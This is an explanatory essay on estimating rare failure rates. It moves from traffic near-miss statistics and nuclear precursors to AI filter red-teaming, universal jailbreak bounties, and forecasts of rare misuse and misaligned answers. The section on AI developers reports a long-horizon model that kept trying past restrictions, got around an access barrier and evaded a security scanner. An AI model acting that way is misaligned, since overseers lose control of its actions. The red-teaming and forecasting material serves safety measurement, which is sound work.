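Traffic engineers call a near miss between road users a conflict, and they measure in seconds how close it came to a collision. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time is used when paths cross, and it is the time between the first road user leaving the shared spot and the second reaching it, such as the 1.2 seconds between a pedestrian leaving a spot and a car passing over it.

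Both measures reach zero in a crash, so they put near misses and crashes on one scale. Cameras can record hundreds of short times at a junction that has a crash only every year or two. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, offers a way to extend the record to zero. Beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold, the observations usually follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If y is how far an observation lies past the threshold, the share of observations at least that extreme is

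(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer, and the shape ξ sets whether the decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further half-second cuts the number of near misses by the same factor.

Suppose cameras at a junction record 1,000 post-encroachment times under two seconds in a month. The table shows three curves an analyst might fit to them.

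| Expected number in a month | ξ = −0.05, σ = 0.235 | ξ = 0, σ = 0.217 | ξ = 0.05, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 seconds | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| Under 1 second | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Under 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Zero (a crash) | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average time between crashes | 5.4 years | 10 months | 3.3 months |

A month of data is barely enough to distinguish these curves, because chance alone shifts a count of 100 by about 10 and a count of 10 by about 3. Yet their forecasts differ by a factor of twenty. Recording for longer narrows the range, and the method still takes much less time than waiting for enough crashes, but the result depends heavily on the curve's shape where there are no observations. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they use extreme-value methods to forecast rare language-model failures.

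Analysts can check a forecast against crash records. At the middle rate in the table, estimating the true crash rate to within 20% takes 96 crashes, or 80 years at one junction. Twenty similar junctions would have that many in four years, and the records for past years may already exist. But if people fail to report 60% of crashes, as one of the studies behind the RAND report suggested, an accurate forecast will be two and a half times the recorded rate.

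The method also assumes that crashes have the same causes as near misses and differ only in degree. That is plausible for drivers who misjudge a gap, since some misjudge it slightly and a few misjudge it by enough to crash. But a driver who is looking at a phone and never sees the pedestrian may produce no near misses of the usual kind before the crash, and a curve fitted to misjudged gaps won't account for crashes like that.

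### When the safety driver takes over

Companies that test driverless cars on public roads usually have to keep a trained driver on board. When the driver takes control, or the car hands over control, testers record a disengagement. Disengagements are far more common than serious accidents, and California publishes them. They became less frequent as companies drove more miles, but extending that trend may not reliably predict safety.

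Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability-growth models, the kind Butler and Finelli used for software bugs, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. The models forecast later disengagements well, especially when corrected for their past errors. Zhao and colleagues recommend the models for planning tests but reject them as evidence that a car is safe.

Their main objection is that a disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers take over when nothing is wrong, because they don't trust the car with an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations that end well by luck. Analysts could correct for these errors if they stayed constant, but drivers become less attentive and more trusting as the car improves, so the errors change.

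Suppose a test car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, and its driver takes over in 95 of them. An update halves the dangerous situations to 50, but the driver has relaxed and now takes over in only 40. Driver takeovers, or disengagements, have fallen by 58%, but the number of dangerous situations that nobody dealt with has doubled from five to ten.

Publishing the disengagement rate can also make tests more dangerous, because a company that wants a better rate can tell its drivers to wait longer before they take over. Zhao and colleagues warn that the measure gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the car's safety. A falling rate can also hide a bad software update.

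They see a possible use for the trend as a source of prior belief in a Bayesian calculation. Somebody would first have to remove the needless takeovers from the logs and add the dangerous situations that everyone missed. They would also have to check the model's most confident forecasts, since conservative arguments rely on high confidence in a very low failure rate. The zero-failure formula requires 299 correct forecasts in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model's "99% certain" forecasts are wrong at most 1% of the time. Monthly forecasts over 51 months would supply only 51.

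### Why the ratio of minor to serious accidents varies

Many safety programmes assume that serious accidents occur in a fixed proportion to minor ones. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and proposed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. People usually draw this as a pyramid. If the proportion were fixed, a factory could estimate its rate of major injuries from its rate of minor ones, and halving the minor injuries would halve the major ones too.

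Such proportions have changed considerably in the nuclear industry. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, tabulates precursors by their conditional probability. Analysts used the same models and screening in 1990 and 1991 and found 28 precursors each year, but the number with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000 rose from 6 to 14, while the number in the lowest band fell from 11 to 6. Some of that change will be chance. A larger change came after Three Mile Island. Using the same criteria, analysts found about 9 precursors per 1,000 reports in 1969–1979 and about 7 in 1980–1981, yet their estimate of the core-damage rate fell to a fourteenth of its earlier value. The later precursors were much less dangerous, partly because plants had more protection against what might follow.

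Crash severity can shift in the same way. Waymo's cars had one serious crash for every 61 injury crashes, compared with one for every 18 for human drivers, but Waymo's ratio is imprecise because it is based on only three serious crashes.

The pyramid fails most clearly when minor and serious accidents have different causes. A factory might have 300 slips a year, none of them fatal, and ten gas leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. If new flooring halves the slips, total accidents fall by 48%, but the risk of death does not change. A precursor therefore has to share its causes with the accident it stands for, which is why the NRC looks for events that could lead to core damage and ignores minor injuries to workers.

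The conditional probability also has to stay about the same while the count is in use. Better safeguards after a precursor lower it, and inattentive supervision raises it. A change in counting methods can also look like a change in risk. Sattison says that the NRC's annual reports up to 1997 cannot show the overall trend in risk, because the criteria for choosing events and the models for analysing them kept changing. Grouping precursors by severity helps show when the mix shifts, but analysts still need to update the conditional probabilities regularly.

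A count becomes less reliable once people have a reason to lower it. A hospital ward that gets a bonus for few near misses may stop reporting them. Nuclear plant operators would also prefer fewer precursors, but the nuclear programme has unusually strong protection against hiding them. Sattison describes a legal duty to report in a standard format, permanent NRC inspectors at every plant who can notice an omission, and penalties severe enough to make compliance almost complete.

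### Smaller incidents at AI developers

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes incidents that look like precursors. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When the model met a restriction that would have stopped earlier models, it often kept trying. In one case it got around a barrier that should have blocked outside access and posted its results publicly, and in another it evaded a security scanner. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught this behaviour.

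OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer runs. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step could look acceptable by itself. It then restored limited access. Although nobody outside OpenAI knows how frequent the incidents were, they pointed to dangerous sequences before an accident, which Minogue considered the most reliable use of precursors.

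These incidents are hard to turn into a rate because OpenAI gives neither the number of attempts nor the number of sessions. The precursor would be an attempt by the model to get around a restriction, and the conditional probability would be the chance that the safeguards and staff fail to stop it and serious harm follows. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. If that period covers 100 independent sessions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of serious circumvention per session. With 10,000 sessions, the bound would be 0.03%.

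OpenAI tested part of the second factor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. Even exact counts from a small set would leave the miss rate very uncertain. If the safeguards had missed 2 actions out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1% to 32%. The safeguards may also work better on the incidents that prompted them than on new ones.

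To calculate a rate, outsiders would need the number of incidents at each level of severity, under fixed definitions, and the total number of sessions or hours of use over which they were counted. Developers would have to report both figures separately for each model version and level of access, because a change in either could alter the risk. They would also have to report how much of the use they monitored and what share of known incidents their monitors detect. Without this information, a company that finds more incidents because it monitors more closely will seem to have the more dangerous model.

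Voluntary reports would tend to come from the companies most willing to disclose embarrassing failures. Sattison lists proprietary information and fear of repercussions among the barriers that any precursor programme must remove, and says companies need incentives or regulation to take part. AI would probably need a body that can receive confidential details, check them against a developer's logs and publish totals.

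With such reports, 50 attempts in 100,000 independent sessions would put the rate of attempts at 1 in 2,000, with a margin of about 28%. The conditional probability would be much harder to estimate. Developers can plant harmless test cases to measure how often their safeguards stop an attempt, as the hospital did with fake doses, but they cannot safely test how often an attempt that gets through leads to serious harm. Reactor analysts instead use detailed models of each plant. These models were developed over decades, and their estimates were still disputed by a factor of thirty when the programme began. AI developers do not yet seem to have an agreed model of how a minor breach by an agent would develop into a disaster.

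## Language-model filters tested by hired reviewers and attackers

AI developers have tested filters at length. A filter, or classifier, is a second model that checks a language model's output and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Testers count a failure when the filter accepts a dangerous output. They can measure how often this happens on ordinary text by paying people to label a large random sample. If some users will deliberately try to beat the filter, testers can also pay people to attack it and record how long they take to beat it.

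In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested a language-model filter with hired reviewers and attackers. Its researchers wanted a filter that, as far as they could tell, never let a failure through, as practice for AI systems whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe. The task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) was simple. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt from fan fiction, and the filter had to block any sentence that introduced a new injury to a person or an animal. Even a cut or a bruise counted, as did illness and death.

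### Two misses among 2,447 injuries

Hired reviewers first labelled about 268,000 snippets, each an excerpt and its added sentence, from stories chosen because injuries were likely in them. The researchers used 166,210 snippets for training and the rest for checking. For the final test they drew another 100,033 without favouring violent stories. Two reviewers labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers found injuries in 2,447, or 2.4%.

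The final filter missed two of the harmful snippets. It also rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, because the researchers had set it to block anything it scored above 0.18% on a scale from 0 to 100%. This strict threshold barely affected the quality of the model's writing. When the filter rejected a sentence, the model wrote another, and readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues don't know whether the effect on quality would be as small for other tasks.

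With two failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6.3/n, where n can reasonably be the number of injuries or the number of snippets. Dividing by the 2,447 injuries gives 0.26%, so the filter misses at most about 1 injury in 390. Dividing by all 100,033 snippets gives an upper bound of about 1 in 16,000 on the share of snippets that contain an injury and get past the filter. This second bound also depends on how common injuries are in the stories. It would be ten times higher for war stories with ten times as many injuries, but the first would stay the same if the injuries were equally easy to recognise.

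Readers of the filtered stories see only accepted sentences, so neither figure is quite the failure rate they would encounter. Some stories also need many attempts before the filter accepts one. Ziegler and colleagues gave those stories more weight and estimated 2.2 failures per 100,000 accepted sentences, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.6. The rate can't be zero, because the filter had already failed twice. They warn that the upper limit is probably too low, since the sample may have missed a few rare failures with large weights.

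The test was far too small to compare versions of the filter. The version from before the researchers trained it on deliberate attacks had also missed two injuries, and one intermediate version had missed three. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 2 to 1 per 100,000 snippets with 80% power would take about 2.4 million labelled snippets, by the usual approximation. Testing both versions on the same snippets would reduce that number if they tended to miss the same ones.

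Labelling errors also matter at such low rates. The first two reviewers disagreed about 391 snippets, while the final filter had only two misses, and both were debatable when the researchers reread them. In one, a character "didn't look so good" the last time someone saw him, which might mean that he was hurt or only drunk. A slightly different definition of injury could have reduced the number of misses to zero. Conversely, a miss would go uncounted if both reviewers overlooked an injury that the filter accepted.

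### Minutes to find a new failure

Ziegler and colleagues expected very low failure rates to be hard to measure, because people could check tens of thousands of outputs before release but not the hundreds of millions that a system might produce in use. They therefore used two surrogate measures, both based on adversarial examples, which are inputs written to make a model fail.

The first measure was the share of adversarial examples that a filter missed. The researchers collected injurious snippets that had fooled a filter, added them to its training data and trained it again. After each round, the new filter missed fewer of the examples aimed at other versions. But this share doesn't show how often a filter would fail in use, because the researchers kept only examples that had fooled the filter they targeted. Every filter therefore missed 100% of the examples aimed at it.

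The other measure was the average time a contractor needed to find a new failure. Some contractors worked unaided, and others had a tool that suggested edits. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original filter | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

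Measuring how long contractors take to find a failure takes much less work than measuring how often failures occur in random snippets. Either estimate requires about 96 failures for a 20% margin of error. Contractors who find one every 26 minutes would need about 42 hours to find 96. If 2 in 100,000 random snippets are failures, reviewers would have to label about 4.8 million snippets to find as many.

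Nobody knows how to convert between the time contractors take to make a filter fail and its failure rate in a random test. Adversarial training doubled the time to failure, but the filter still missed two injuries in the random test. Both results are possible because contractors search among unusual sentences that a story generator might hardly ever write, and a filter could improve a great deal on those without improving on ordinary ones.

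In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), the lead researcher later wrote that the team "fell well short" of its target and that its original blog post had been too positive. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not reduced their rate. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, contractors took longer to find failures mainly because they had to abandon a familiar style.

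The contractors' instructions also affected the result. They had to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases with vague or implied injuries. After the paper came out, one of the researchers looked for an obvious failure instead, and in about 40 minutes he found a sentence in which a character plainly dies. The 26-minute average is therefore the time it took to find the kind of failure that contractors had reason to look for.

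Ziegler considered the experiment evidence that high reliability would not be easy to achieve, but he thought a better-run project on a more suitable task might still achieve it with the same method. The filter was a small model that had learned little from its adversarial examples, and the team had retrained it only once while collecting examples with its best tool.

### Thousands of hours without a universal bypass

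Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it generates their training examples from a written list of rules, or constitution. A random sample of ordinary traffic would contain few dangerous requests, and somebody who meant harm would keep changing a request until it worked. Anthropic therefore hired people to attack the filters and measured the size of the test by the hours they spent.

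Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that defeats the filter on nearly all questions of a given kind. To succeed, a method had to produce answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants submitted 113 reports over about two months, and none met this standard.

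Sharma and colleagues estimated the total hours participants spent from usage logs, calibrated with a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which they usually describe as "over 3,000 hours". If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one universal bypass per 1,570 hours, or one per 1,080 hours at the low end of the interval. If each active participant counts as a trial instead, the upper bound is 1.6% of similar people succeeding with similar effort.

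These figures depend heavily on what counts as a failure. One report seemed to contain a universal bypass, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which released some text after the filter had flagged it. They excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the filter, but an attacker would still have got the answers. Counting the report as a failure raises the bound to one per 1,000 hours.

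Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a bypass that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Nine reports, or about one per 520 hours, answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal bypasses because a novice would need detailed, reliable help with many steps of a long process. They also think many of the high-scoring answers exploited the grading system and were less useful than their scores implied. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

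The filter in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was impractical for Anthropic to offer it to customers. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a large set of computer-generated attacks. Some were new, but nobody had adapted them to the filter's responses, as a determined attacker would.

### The public trial of February 2025

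Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal bypass and called another case borderline.

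One success in 3,700 hours is consistent with none in 4,720. If the true rate had been one per 3,700 hours in both tests, the 4,720-hour test would have had a 28% chance of producing no successes. If all four people count as successes, the rate is one per 925 hours, and the chance of no successes in 4,720 hours falls to 0.6%. The filter, the questions and the grading may all have differed between the tests, so even the second comparison can't establish which filter was stronger.

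The timing of the successes is another reason to doubt that hours can be treated as independent trials. If people spread their effort evenly over the week, they worked about 2,640 hours in the first five days without a success, which gives an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. In the last two days they succeeded about once every 265 hours, more than three times the upper bound. If each of the four who succeeded had been equally likely to do so on any day, the chance of all four succeeding in the last two days would have been 0.7%. Participants had to work through the questions in order, and they presumably learned from their failures. Anthropic also announced prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

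Some conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas somebody planning real harm would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered a filter and then repair the weakness.

### The next versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report similar paid tests of four versions. They count a finding as high-risk if one method gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal bypass has to get answers to all eight.

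| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts | Universal bypasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that checks the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and its single high-risk finding took 30 hours. This version had the lowest rate of high-risk findings of the four, but one finding is weak evidence of an improvement. If it had been no better than the earlier design, the chance of one finding or none in 198,000 attempts would have been about 12%. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions together, which had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. A difference that large in their favour would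 arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. These calculations treat every attempt as independent and ignore changes in the questions and prizes between tests.

Finding no universal bypasses in the production version is also weaker evidence than finding none in the first test, because the production version was tested for fewer hours. The upper bound on its bypass rate is one per 580 hours, compared with one per 1,570 in the first test. The production filter may well be better, but the hours alone can't establish that.

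False alarms are much easier to measure, because harmless requests are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues ran the production version on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. A developer can therefore estimate a filter's false-alarm rate quite precisely while having only a loose bound on how often it fails against an attacker.

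### Skill, persistence and the number of attackers

The bound from a test that finds no bypass applies only to people who resemble the testers. Suppose 2% of the hours in the first test, or about 94 hours, came from experts who find a universal bypass once in 100 hours on average, and nobody else ever finds one. The test would have had a 39% chance of finding nothing. The bound of one per 1,570 hours would be correct for the whole group, but a team made up entirely of such experts would find bypasses about 16 times as often as the bound allows.

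No participant in the paid programme found a universal bypass of the two-stage filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't give the number of hours those experts spent, so the table can't include their results.

The time each attacker spends matters as well as the total. Active participants in the first test averaged 26 hours each, for a total of 4,720. In the later tests, the four universal bypasses of the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one for the next version took 100. Many people in the first test may have stopped before they had much chance of success. Forty-seven people working 100 hours each would have spent about the same total time and better tested what a patient attacker can do.

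Participants in the first test qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to develop a stronger method. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a larger incentive might have led to more powerful attacks. They also selected participants partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible for a programme about weapons but makes the group less like the people the filter is meant to stop.

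The more people attack a filter, the lower the rate of universal bypasses has to be. One person who finds a universal bypass can share it, so a developer needs to know the chance that anybody will succeed. If people spend 100,000 hours a year attacking a filter, and the developer will accept a 10% chance of a universal bypass in that year, the rate has to be below about one per 950,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2.8 million hours without a success, about 600 times as many as in the first test. The first test paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and at the same rate the larger test would cost about $57 million. Rapid repairs could make a higher discovery rate acceptable, but the developer would then have to show how quickly it notices a bypass.

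Automation further weakens the link between hours of human testing and risk. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an automated attacker that found more serious bypasses than human testers in 23 of 24 biological-safety settings, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

Attacks on a filter also provide no evidence about traffic that bypasses it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap of this kind. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public and probably had little interest in weapons, so the number of chats does not measure the danger. But if 1% of dangerous requests reach a model by an unfiltered route, the filter will miss at least 1% of them, however many hours of attack it has withstood.

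## Forecasting language-model failures too rare for the test set

In the filter tests, each labelled snippet or attack showed only whether the filter caught the failure or missed it. Testers can get more information from a language model. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. If a harmful sentence has ten tokens, each with a 10% chance, the model will write it on average once in 10 billion responses. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate that figure from a single run. By the rule of three, showing through sampling alone that the sentence is that rare would take 30 billion responses, none of them containing it.

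In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast failures among tens of thousands. Their forecasts rely on each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one response to it shows the behaviour in question. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% causes a failure about once in 100 tries. A tester who tries it once will probably record a pass, so a single try usually won't distinguish it from a query that fails once in a billion tries.

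### Why the worst few queries matter most

Suppose a service receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each one once. The chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

When this chance is small, it is close to the sum of the elicitation probabilities, so a few large values can outweigh all the others. If 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and one has 5%, that one query accounts for 98% of the risk.

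A forecaster therefore needs to know how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. The highest among 1,000 queries will be near the level that one query in 1,000 exceeds, and the highest among 100,000 will be near the level that one in 100,000 exceeds. A forecaster who tests 1,000 queries can measure the first level but has to extrapolate to the second.

### Extending a line from the ten highest values

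Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They rank the test queries by score and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score ψ where S(ψ) = 1/n, then convert that score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

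The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which traffic engineers use to estimate how often crashes happen from records of near misses. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three families of curves, and the tail of one family, the Gumbel, is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a model's average error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of the computing used rises. They reason that trying more queries is like training for longer. The analogy is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail is straight.

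Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries about a dangerous chemical. The highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴, and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸, which about one query in 100 exceeds. For simplicity, this example draws the line through only those two points. From the tenth highest to the highest, −ln p halves from 18.4 to 9.2 while the share of queries exceeding p falls tenfold. Along the straight line, −ln p halves again with each further tenfold drop in that share.

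| Number of queries | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −0.14 | 32% | Forecast |

If the line is right, a test that answers 1,000 queries once each has about a 0.6% chance of producing at least one failure. Answering 100,000 queries once each raises the chance to 43%. About ten of those 100,000 queries would account for nearly four-fifths of the expected failures.

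The forecast also depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. If the highest value had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1.1% instead of 10%, and if it had been 10⁻³, the forecast would have been 38%. Even when the true tail lies exactly on the line in the table, the highest of 1,000 values falls below 10⁻⁵ about one time in eight and above 10⁻³ about one time in three. Fitting ten points makes the forecast steadier than relying on the highest value alone, but Jones and colleagues still list its sensitivity to the choice of test set as a limitation.

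### How close the forecasts came

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each, designed to get instructions out of another model. The researchers divided the queries into small test sets and separate large sets that represented real use. They then compared each forecast for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models with the highest elicitation probability in the large set.

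Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the worst-query settings, with deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the figure was 72%. The log-normal baseline used for comparison fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table converts both methods' average errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

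| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Misuse: chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned answers: highest probability | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 times | 12,500 times |

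An average error of a factor of 47 seems large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must miss by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000. They hardly helped the log-normal baseline, whose curve depends mostly on ordinary queries.

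The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so both methods are biased. The line's bias towards overestimates is safer, but a developer who relied on a single forecast from it would still have about a one in three chance of underestimating the risk.

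Most of these tests defined a failure as one fixed sentence that named a key ingredient or step, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. But a model could give the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a query in the larger set did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. That figure doesn't include false alarms.

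However, sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries takes 100,000 responses, ten times as many as answering all 10,000 queries once. The method therefore saves little when testers must sample, unless the deployment is much larger than those in this experiment or testers can drop unpromising queries early.

The tests of misaligned actions used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that make a model act as, say, a medical or sales assistant. Under each prompt, the tested model answered questions with two options, one of them a misaligned action. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere.

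The forecasts of the highest probability look much more accurate here than in the misuse tests, but probabilities on a two-way choice leave less room for large errors. The average error grew to a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline, when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%. Developers would most need a forecast in those cases. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions. Jones and colleagues also warn that a model's choices on a small set of artificial questions may not match its behavior on open-ended tasks.

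A less demanding use of the forecasts is choosing which of two models should write attack queries when the better one costs more. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### A tail that bends and queries the test lacks

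These experiments checked whether the line stays straight only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the tests, or three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six, although Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The reliability-growth models for flight software raised the same problem of untested extrapolation, over eleven powers of ten.

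Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real users' prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, was roughly 60 times too low. They chose that example to show a large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts gave larger underestimates.

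Jones and colleagues had mostly found overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum can explain both results by separating the causes of error. Random variation among the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the tail bends, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on which way it bends. If real use contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast will be too low.

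Suppose one query in 10,000 arrives in an unusual format and has an elicitation probability of 50%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the other queries. The line in the earlier example predicts about 0.6 failures in 100,000 queries, but the unusual queries alone would cause about five. The forecast can be this far too low even when the test is a random sample of real use.

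Forecasts can also be wrong if the test set isn't a fair sample of deployment queries. Jones and colleagues set this problem aside by drawing test and deployment queries from the same source and assuming that attackers would not adapt. They suggest building test sets from past use or small trial releases. OpenAI estimates how common behaviours are by simulating deployment, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach loses resolution once events become rare enough.

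Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. This training can only straighten the tail for the kinds of query in the training prompts, so a new kind of attack could still make the forecast too low.

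### Importance sampling

Testers can sometimes avoid extrapolating by using importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare probabilities. They sample from an altered source that produces failures more often. To correct for this, they weight each failure by its probability under the original source divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a model fails once in a million responses, and an altered copy produces every failing response 100,000 times as often. The copy then fails 10% of the time, so 1,000 responses contain about 100 failures. Each one counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, and the estimate is

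100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million.

With 100 failures, the margin of error is about 20%. Getting the same precision from the original model would take about 96 million responses.

The example works well because the copy makes every failure more common by the same factor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when the altered source rarely produces some of the failures. Suppose the model really fails ten times in a million. One of those failures is of a kind that the copy makes 100,000 times as common, and the other nine are of a kind it leaves as rare as before. More than 99% of tests with 1,000 responses will contain only the first kind and give an estimate near 1 in a million, ten times too low. In the remaining tests, a single failure of the second kind counts at full weight and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The average over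 many tests is correct, but almost every test is badly wrong, and the testers have no reason to suspect it because they see plenty of failures.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original, unaltered model. While it is generating responses, they use its internal signals to estimate which partial responses are most likely to end in the rare event, and move more of the sampling effort to those. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

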